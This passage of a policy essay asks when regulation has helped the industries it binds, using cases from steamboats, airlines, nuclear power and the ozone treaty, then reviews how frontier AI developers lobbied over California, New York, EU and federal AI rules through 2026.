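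Today's start-ups therefore have reason to be wary, and some are staying out of INPO. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, partly because it trusts the industry's own safety culture. If Rees is right that INPO depends on the regulator, cutting government inspections could weaken INPO as well as the NRC.

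### Airlines ask for rules

In the early 1920s almost anyone in the United States could fly any aircraft, and crashes by stunt pilots put off passengers, investors and insurers. Manufacturers and airlines lobbied for federal regulation, and Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, remarked on how unusual this was. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft, and it paid for lighted airways that no single company would have built.

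The number of airline passengers rose from about 6,000 in 1926 to more than 170,000 in 1929, but the law deserves only some of the credit. In 1926 the government had also begun paying private airlines to carry mail, and Charles Lindbergh's flight from New York to Paris in 1927 made flying much more popular. The companies' lobbying is better evidence that the law helped them, because it suggests they expected to gain, although they had also asked for the airways, which were a subsidy.

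### The man with the red flag

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, often called the Red Flag Act, cut the 1861 speed limits for self-propelled road vehicles from 10 miles an hour to 4 in the country and from 5 to 2 in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag.

Parliament had real dangers in mind. The vehicles of 1865 were mostly steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, and they frightened horses and damaged roads. Railways and the horse trade also stood to gain from limits on a competitor, and some lobbied for them.

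The law suited later machines poorly because it treated a light motor car like a 14-ton engine. Parliament dropped the general requirement for a flag in 1878 but still required a person to walk ahead. At the limit of 4 miles an hour, the 60 miles from London to Brighton took 15 hours, so no car could compete with a horse, however powerful its engine. In 1896 Parliament freed light vehicles from these rules and raised the limit to 14 miles an hour, which cut the journey to a little over four hours.

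The law could have held back British car makers for only about eight of the thirty years before 1896, though critics have long claimed that it cost Britain its lead in motor cars. Petrol cars did not go on sale until the late 1880s, in Germany. Britain had steam coaches in the 1830s, but high road tolls and competition from railways had ended most of those services long before 1865.

Production figures suggest that the delay mattered but did not last. By 1913, 17 years after repeal, Britain had overtaken Germany. It made about 34,000 motor vehicles that year, compared with 23,000 in Germany and 45,000 in France. The United States made about 485,000, mainly because it had a much larger market and Henry Ford had learned to build cars cheaply. The law did hurt the companies that opposed it, and unlike the steamboat owners, they had no reason to change their minds. It may also have kept some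 British engineers from ever starting a car company, a loss that production figures can't measure.

Nobody knows how many accidents the law prevented. It probably prevented some by keeping vehicles off the roads, which also harmed the industry.

### Counting accidents that did not happen

Governments usually pass safety laws after a disaster, so the period before a law tends to look unusually dangerous, and accidents would often fall afterwards even if the law did nothing. Langlois and colleagues dealt with this by using a trend over 27 years instead of comparing 1853 with the year before, when explosions on the western rivers killed about 240 people.

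Even a long record can be weak evidence when accidents are rare. American power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 450 years when the core melted at Three Mile Island, and they have since run for about 4,500 more without another meltdown. If the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a one in eleven chance of falling in the first 450 of those 4,950 years. This is fair but inconclusive evidence that reactors became safer, and it doesn't show why.

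Comparing companies over the same period can help identify the cause, as it did for the 1964 disclosure law, and the worst reactors did improve most after 1979. But when one accident damages every company's reputation, comparing companies cannot show how the industry would have fared without the rule. That requires comparing countries, and an accident in one country also affects reputations in others. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed its reactors and American plans for new ones stalled, even though INPO's members had done nothing wrong.

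Near misses provide more evidence because they are much more common than disasters. Blandford and May argue in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* that the nuclear industry and its regulators must study them as carefully as major accidents. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than half an inch of metal to hold back the cooling water. Both the NRC and INPO had been inspecting the plant for years.

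## Which conditions separate the rules that paid from those that did not?

The same American regulator somewhat helped the companies that ran nuclear reactors but badly hurt those that built them. Comparisons like this, across food, drugs, shares, networks and accidents, suggest six conditions under which a rule helps the industry that has to obey it.

### Six conditions that can fail

A condition is only useful if evidence could show that it doesn't hold, so each of these comes with a way to fail.

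- Buyers cannot judge quality, and they hold back because of it. This fails if they buy freely anyway, as patients apparently did with medicines before 1962.
- One firm's failure hurts all of them. This fails if customers just move to a competitor. After the 2006 outbreak it held for spinach growers but failed for leafy greens as a whole, because shoppers bought other salads.
- The regulator is competent and believed. This fails if inspectors miss the defects they are looking for, or if buyers ignore their approval.
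- Compliance cost is small against the gain. This can hold for large firms and fail for small ones.
- The rule binds all serious rivals. This fails if customers can easily switch to a seller who doesn't comply, including a foreign one.
- The rule does not freeze a changing technology. This fails if a better product would break the rule, or if the requirements change faster than firms can build.

Doubtful buyers, shared damage and interoperability are sources of gain. The other four conditions (the regulator, cost, coverage and technology) determine whether the industry keeps that gain. A rule should therefore benefit an industry as a whole when at least one source of gain exists and all four of these conditions are favorable. When they aren't, a rule may still benefit a few firms by protecting them from the rest.

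### DuPont and the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a good test because one industry faced two rules on the same product and only the later one looked profitable. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and for cleaning electronics. The American company DuPont made about half the US supply and a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation.

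DuPont promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health, and meanwhile it fought restrictions, warning that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its aerosols, and other consumer brands followed. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols, but European governments did not. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997), DuPont and other American makers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. Excess capacity at American factories kept prices low. Smith (1998) puts DuPont's after-tax profit on CFCs at 3 percent of sales in the early 1980s.

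DuPont had already identified several substitutes, but the usable ones cost more, and customers would not switch while they could still buy CFCs, so the company stopped funding the research.

British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The next year DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would destroy a significant amount of ozone, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and only a few large companies could afford the plants to make them. Customers could bear the price because the gas was a small part of an appliance's cost. A $500 refrigerator containing $1 worth of CFC would cost only $7 more if the substitute were eight times the price. But DuPont could not take cheap CFCs off the market by itself, so it needed a rule that covered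 its competitors. Its support for a treaty depended on assurances that European makers would gain no advantage.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by 2000. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would phase out CFCs entirely, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to a full phase-out by 2000. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement a partial solution and credits later developments with transforming it. DuPont pushed for some of these developments, and by 1991 it was urging the US government to speed up the phase-out.

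DuPont's executives said that science alone drove the decision. One told Congress that nobody discussed its financial effect in the week of the 1988 announcement. That may be true, since the company had settled its direction in 1986. But Smith notes that DuPont raised spending on substitutes to its normal research level only after governments signed the treaty. DuPont also believed that strict American limits were coming anyway, so a treaty looked better than the realistic alternative, another American rule like the one from 1978.

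There is better evidence that DuPont expected to gain than that it did. Its CFC sales were about $600 million a year, so a 3 percent margin meant profits of about $18 million. By 1993 it had invested more than $500 million in substitutes. If it wanted a 10 percent return, the substitutes had to earn $50 million a year to justify the investment and more than $68 million to leave DuPont better off than when it sold CFCs.

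Several setbacks made it harder for DuPont to profit from the limits on CFCs. Electronics companies, which bought its most profitable CFC, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning altogether. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs. In 1990 it also limited HCFCs, the substitutes DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 percent of future demand. Maxwell and Briscoe give no profit figures, but they conclude that the few large producers won and that small ones, especially in developing countries, lost.

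Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, calls the Montreal Protocol a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers. The treaty also covered the pesticide methyl bromide, but that phase-out ran late, and the United States sought exemptions to protect its market share. Governments seem to have moved quickly on CFCs partly because the largest producers had more expensive substitutes to sell.

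### How the conditions fit the cases

The table rates sixteen rules. "Partly" means that a condition held for some firms, or that the evidence is divided.

| Rule | Buyers held back | Shared damage | Believed regulator | Small cost | Bound rivals | Technology left open | Who gained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat export inspection, 1891 | yes | yes | partly | yes | no | yes | Exporters, mainly the big packers | Moderate |
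| Meat Inspection Act, 1906 | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes | Big packers | Moderate for them, weak for the industry |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades, 1998 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | Restaurants with an A | Fairly strong |
| California leafy greens agreement, 2007 | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes | yes | Unclear | Weak |
| Proof that drugs work, 1962 | no | partly | yes | partly | yes | partly | Largest drug makers | Fairly strong |
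| Share disclosure, 1964 | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | Outside shareholders | Strong |
| Bulletin Board disclosure, 1999 | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | Companies that already reported | Fairly strong |
| TCP/IP on the ARPANET, 1983 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | Users and new firms such as Cisco | Moderate |
| Federal order to buy OSI, 1990 | no | no | no | no | no | no | Nobody | Fairly strong |
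| Telephone equipment rules, 1975 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | New equipment makers | Fairly strong |
| Steamboat law, 1838 | partly | yes | no | yes | no | partly | Nobody | Fairly strong |
| Steamboat law, 1852 | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Passengers, and owners who lost fewer boats | Strong on safety, weak on demand |
| Rules for running reactors, after 1979 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Reactor operators | Moderate |
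| Rules for building reactors, 1970s | no | yes | partly | no | yes | no | Nobody | Moderate |
| Red Flag Act, 1865 | no | no | partly | no | no | no | Perhaps railways and the horse trade | Weak |
| Ozone treaty, 1987 | no | partly | yes | partly | yes | partly | Largest chemical makers | Moderate |

The conditions identify failures better than successes. Four rules left the regulated industry no better off: the OSI order, the 1838 steamboat law, the reactor-building rules and the Red Flag Act. Each clearly failed at least two of the last four conditions, and no other rule in the table clearly failed more than one. But anyone who rates old cases knows how they turned out, which makes it easy to judge that a rule that did badly was too costly. A fair test would rate new rules before their results were known.

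Some cases don't fit this pattern. The 1852 steamboat law met almost every condition, yet there is little sign that it brought more passengers, and meat exports fell after the strict law of 1906. Safety can improve without buyers noticing, or a competitor such as the railway can take the customers anyway.

The drug law of 1962 and the ozone treaty are a different kind of exception. Buyers were not holding back in either case, but the largest companies still benefited, apparently because the rules weakened their competitors or removed a cheap product. In the network cases the industry grew, but AT&T, IBM and Digital, which had the most to lose, did not clearly share in that growth. Even when every condition holds, the gain can go to firms that did not exist when the rule was made.

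### Can strict rules repay their cost?

Northern Telecom, a Canadian telephone-equipment maker, spent $1 million on new hardware to stop using CFCs and saved $4 million on chemicals and waste disposal, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Economists have argued for more than thirty years about how common such cases are. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed in 1991 that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive, an idea now known as the Porter hypothesis. Porter and van der Linde (1995) developed it in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, arguing that pollution is often a sign of wasted materials and that a well-designed rule can prompt "innovation offsets", savings or improvements that make up for some or all of the rule's cost.

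Researchers divide the hypothesis into forms that need different evidence:

- The weak form holds that well-designed environmental rules lead firms to innovate.
- The strong form holds that this innovation often more than repays the cost of complying.
- The narrow form holds that flexible rules, such as pollution taxes, encourage more innovation than rules that dictate a technology.

Suppose a rule costs a firm 10 and prompts an invention worth 6. The weak form holds because the rule led to an invention, but the strong form does not, because the firm is still 4 worse off. The invention would have to be worth more than 10 for the strong form to hold.

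The standard objection is that a firm out to maximise profit would have found the invention without a rule. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) collects several replies. A manager may keep postponing an investment that costs money now and pays later. Managers who know more than their bosses may exaggerate what a cleaner process would cost, and a rule takes away some of that advantage. Competitors may copy part of any invention, so no firm invests enough until a rule makes them all do it. These replies show that a free gain is possible but give little indication of how often it happens.

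The weak form of the Porter hypothesis has good support. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, pooled 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, examined 84 highly cited papers and found that researchers confirm the weak form most often and reject the narrow and strong forms much more often. But *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, a review of 1,035 publications, finds consistent support for the narrow form as well. The narrow form remains unsettled because the reviews cover different sets of papers and, as Lah and Kotnik note, researchers don't agree on how to measure innovation or productivity.

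More green innovation doesn't necessarily mean more innovation overall. One study of American paper mills found that strict rules shifted investment from raising productivity to cutting pollution.

Evidence for the strong form is much weaker. Paul Lanoie and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries and found that stricter rules led to more innovation. The innovation improved business results, but not by enough to offset the harm the rules had done. An American study of 1.2 million yearly plant records from 1972 to 1993 found that productivity at polluting plants was 4.8 percent lower in counties with strict air-pollution rules. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezlepretre and Sato, 2017) reviews the literature and concludes that the benefits of innovation don't appear large enough to outweigh the costs to regulated companies.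 It also finds that the harm to trade, jobs and productivity is small compared with general trends.

Timing may explain some of the poor results, because many studies measure productivity in the year a rule takes effect, before firms have had time to innovate. In an earlier study of 17 Quebec manufacturing sectors, Lanoie's group found that stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year and raised it slightly in the second. By the fourth year, modest gains had more than made up for the loss.

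*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) is the largest pooled study, covering 103 publications and more than 2,000 estimates. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely for states, regions and countries than for firms and industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong form, in which rules raise a country's competitiveness over time. It would also be expected if rules usually cost firms little and bring them little. The OECD calls the evidence inconclusive. It explains that a rule can push out weak firms and shift production to more productive ones, so a country can gain while many of its firms lose.

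Recent papers have not settled which conditions matter. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) supported the strong form of the Porter hypothesis and found larger export gains in countries that pollute more. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, found that environmental taxes raised productivity in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones.

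Environmental rules rarely make customers trust an industry's products more, because pollution mostly harms other people. Polluting industries therefore miss the gain that helped sellers of shares and restaurant meals. The evidence on the Porter hypothesis, which mainly concerns cost and technology, suggests that innovation lowers the cost of complying but seldom makes complying profitable. To gain from a rule, an industry usually needs trust, interoperability or protection as well.

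Porter and van der Linde also gave design advice that supports the sixth condition. They wanted regulators to leave the method to industry, avoid locking in any technology, and keep uncertainty as low as possible. The American rules for building reactors kept changing during construction, contrary to the last recommendation.

### Remembered successes and growing industries

Choosing favourable cases can make regulation look good. In *Regulation: The Unsung Hero in American Innovation*, Mouzoon and Lincoln (2011) of Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, describe five rules, and in every case industry met the standard or was on its way to doing so. One case is the scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's smoke. Scrubbers captured about 75 percent of the gas in the mid-1970s and 95 percent by the mid-1990s, and the cost of building them fell by half. This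 is good evidence for the weak form of the Porter hypothesis. But the number of companies selling scrubbers rose from 1 to 16 in the 1970s, so much of the gain went to the sellers, while the power companies paid.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 rules help the industries that fought them. Writers cover 8 of those 10, because the benefit is surprising, and only 8 of the other 90. Half of the rules they cover will then have helped, although the true share is a tenth. The table has the same weakness, since it includes only rules that someone thought worth studying. Pooled studies such as Cohen and Tubb's reduce the problem because they include dull results, but journals may still prefer to publish striking ones.

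An industry's growth is an equally poor guide to whether a rule helped it. Drug makers, telephone companies and stock markets would all have grown in the twentieth century under almost any rules. Only a few cases in the table have a reasonable comparison, and their results are less favorable to regulation than those of the full list. Companies covered by the 1964 disclosure law did better than their control group, but the American drug industry did worse than Britain's after the 1962 drug law.

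Removing a rule can also show what effect it had. Ending US control of routes and prices in air travel, trucking and railways brought benefits worth tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly to consumers, according to ProMarket. The old rules had evidently protected the companies at their customers' expense.

### When is a gain capture?

A gain that survives these tests may still come from regulatory capture. The usual evidence for capture is that an industry benefited, and Stigler even argued that a law's real purpose "should be deduced from the actual effects". But the economist Roger Noll pointed out that every rule moves money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some.

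Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges it should do the following:

- Say what the public interest is in this case, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
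- Show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A famous letter shows how weak the usual evidence of regulatory capture can be. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the federal railway commission. Olney thought the commission could be "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it is one interested man's prediction and doesn't show what the commission did.

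Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture from strong. Suppose a rule would be worth 100 to the public without industry influence. If lobbying lowers that to 60, the capture is weak, and the public is still better off with the rule. If lobbying lowers it to −10, the capture is strong, and the government should abolish or replace the rule. The distinction matters because critics often treat any sign of influence as a reason to deregulate.

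By this standard, few of the gains in the table count as capture. The largest drug makers gained from the 1962 law, but they had fought it, and nobody has shown that they shaped it to burden small rivals. DuPont acted with intent, but it pushed for faster protection of the ozone layer, which was in the public interest even if customers paid more. It came closer to capture when it lobbied against limits on HCFCs, but Congress adopted them anyway. The 1906 meat law is the strongest candidate for capture because the packers' allies in Congress rewrote it. But the law still made inspection compulsory, and the public may have been better off with inspectors whom the packers did not pay, so any capture was probably weak.

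Carpenter and Moss think airline regulation comes closest of any American case to meeting the full standard, though they have doubts even about that. They accept that demanding proof of intent may make them miss real cases, since companies rarely write down that they want a rule in order to hurt a competitor. A company may also fight a rule, pay to comply with it, and only then discover that it keeps newcomers out. The economist Kip Viscusi suggested that this happened with American limits on cotton dust, because large textile firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could explain the firms' silence equally well. The evidence would be stronger if the firms had lobbied to keep the limits when someone proposed relaxing them.

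## Which rules have frontier AI developers fought, and which have they sought?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a US Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier, and no American law dealt specifically with such systems. But the company had also been lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act. In a 2022 paper obtained by Time magazine, OpenAI told EU officials that its general-purpose models were not in themselves high-risk, a label that would have brought much stricter duties.

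A company can consistently support one rule and oppose another, since companies often object to a bill's terms rather than its principle. It is hard to tell which objection a company has when it says that Congress should decide, because it may sincerely believe that Congress should make the rules, or it may be trying to avoid having any.

### California's first attempt

The first big fight was over SB 1047, a bill California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

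OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued in a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, that safety rules for frontier models belonged at the federal level, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Meta, which publishes some models for anyone to download, objected that a developer can't control what other people do with them.

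In July 2024 Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees with a stated focus on safety, asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency from the bill and to limit lawsuits over harm that hadn't happened yet. Wiener accepted many of its requests. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but stopped short of endorsing it. Elon Musk, who founded the developer xAI, backed the bill. So did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including companies that opposed it.

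Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a rule based on a model's size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Because the bill never became law, nobody knows whether it would have helped the companies that fought it.

### The laws that passed

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which replaced the audits and most of the liability with mandatory disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. This was an objection to the bill's terms rather than to the bill as a whole, although *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI originally opposed. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

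New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to something close to SB 53 before signing it that December, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of all general-purpose models and adds further duties for the most powerful ones. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

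| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours; a new state office oversees developers | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
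| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Document models and respect copyright; test the most powerful models, reduce their risks, secure them and report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of their revenue. In Europe, a developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

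Published figures for compliance costs are scarce. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that bringing a high-risk AI system worth €170,000 into compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, but that was before lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models. SB 53 probably costs the largest developers little, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before it passed. OpenAI had warned that SB 1047 would push engineers out of California. The company remains in San Francisco, but SB 53 is too mild to test that forecast.

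The federal government's access to new models before release began with voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with a federal institute in August 2024. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gives the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before the public gets them. An earlier version, which Trump shelved less than two weeks before signing this one, would have required 90 days, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Early access is much weaker than the premarket approval that new medicines need.

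### How the companies differ

| Company | Opposed | Objected to terms | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU code; one national law in place of state laws; parts of a federal audit bill |
| Anthropic | The 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws | SB 1047 before its amendments | SB 53; EU code; federal audits |
| Google | SB 1047 | EU code, which it signed anyway | One national law in place of state laws |
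| Meta | SB 1047; EU code | | The 2026 White House accord |
| xAI | California's law on disclosing training data | EU code's chapters on transparency and copyright | Musk backed SB 1047; EU code's safety chapter |

Meta has resisted most consistently. It refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the law and show its compliance in some other way. Google signed the code but warned that the act and the code could slow AI in Europe.

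xAI is harder to place. Its founder supported the bill that the rest of the industry fought hardest, yet the company sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI treats that information as a trade secret. It may simply regard safety rules as justified and disclosure rules as a gift to competitors.

### Replacing state laws with a national one

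In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI bills, and offered to let the government test its models in return. That spring the House voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed the Senate to agree, the Financial Times reported. Amodei called the plan "far too blunt" in The New York Times, and K-12 Dive reports that opponents argued it would endanger children online. The Senate removed the plan by 99 votes to 1.

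In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, the White House and Congress were discussing a deal to override some state AI laws in exchange for child-safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

Companies have a reasonable case for a single national law. From January 2027, a developer will have to report the same serious incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, possibly under different definitions. But a national law weaker than the state laws it replaces would also please a company that just wanted less regulation. The content of a federal law therefore matters more than whether a company supports it.

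The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced with cosponsors from both parties in July 2026. It grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years and that one safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee that summer by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

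OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act on 15 September. It was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A week earlier it had asked Congress for mandatory rules on testing, security, incident reporting and monitoring for misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It also wanted models to have to pass alignment tests before deployment. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI also backed four California bills, including ones on independent evaluation and auditor standards, and that Newsom had just signed two of them. OpenAI calls this approach reverse federalism, in which states build a baseline that Congress can later turn into national law.

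On 29 September six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence in the technology, and that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

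### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would assess the developers, who could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

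Safety advocates attacked the draft, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains their main objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The FRONTIER Act does include standards.
- To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'.
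- The court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of failing to block one.
- States could no longer enforce their own frontier AI laws, or suspend a model because of a catastrophic risk.

The 1838 steamboat law also had the first weakness, because its inspectors competed for owners' fees. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that Anthropic's evaluators would likewise compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

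Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on security, on models that escape containment, and on AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft put the company's public proposals into legislative language and left out some things it wanted. Mowshowitz replied that circulating a weak bill still shows what compromise a company will accept (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Cimino conceded that the section on overriding state laws was "not precise enough", and the company promised changes (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

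Anthropic may have written the draft this way to put its business first, or because it feared that the Trump administration, with which it had clashed, would use a broad power to punish it. Hashim thinks this fear played a large part. The fear is an understandable reason to want a court involved, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI spent about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $0.7 million to about $3.1 million. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

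The industry has put far more money into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a single national framework for AI, and its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

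Brockman's donations are personal, so they don't prove what OpenAI wants. But in September the company praised state laws while its president was helping to fund a campaign to override them. Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026) argues that these positions no longer look contradictory alongside OpenAI's request for federal rules, because in each case the company would help write the rule. That fits the evidence on OpenAI reasonably well, though any company that helps make a law could face the same accusation.

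### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As with SB 1047, many employees wanted more than their employers had asked for.

In a September essay, Amodei, who has also proposed oversight modelled on aviation, set out a three-part plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments and industry would manage the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Altman and Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that the industry should police itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

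On 30 November Amodei set out principles for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and lists five elements:

- risk assessments by developers
- outside testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people
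- pacing the frontier as a whole

Under the speed limit, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training. This power is considerably stronger than what Anthropic's October draft allowed, and he proposed it only six weeks after the leak. The company may have changed its position because of the criticism. Cimino had also said that the ideas on pacing were too new for the draft, which is consistent with Amodei publishing them only in September.

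OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how far it can exceed human ability. Developers would agree on the limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before going past each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a shared measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*), but the companies disagree about how to measure capability.

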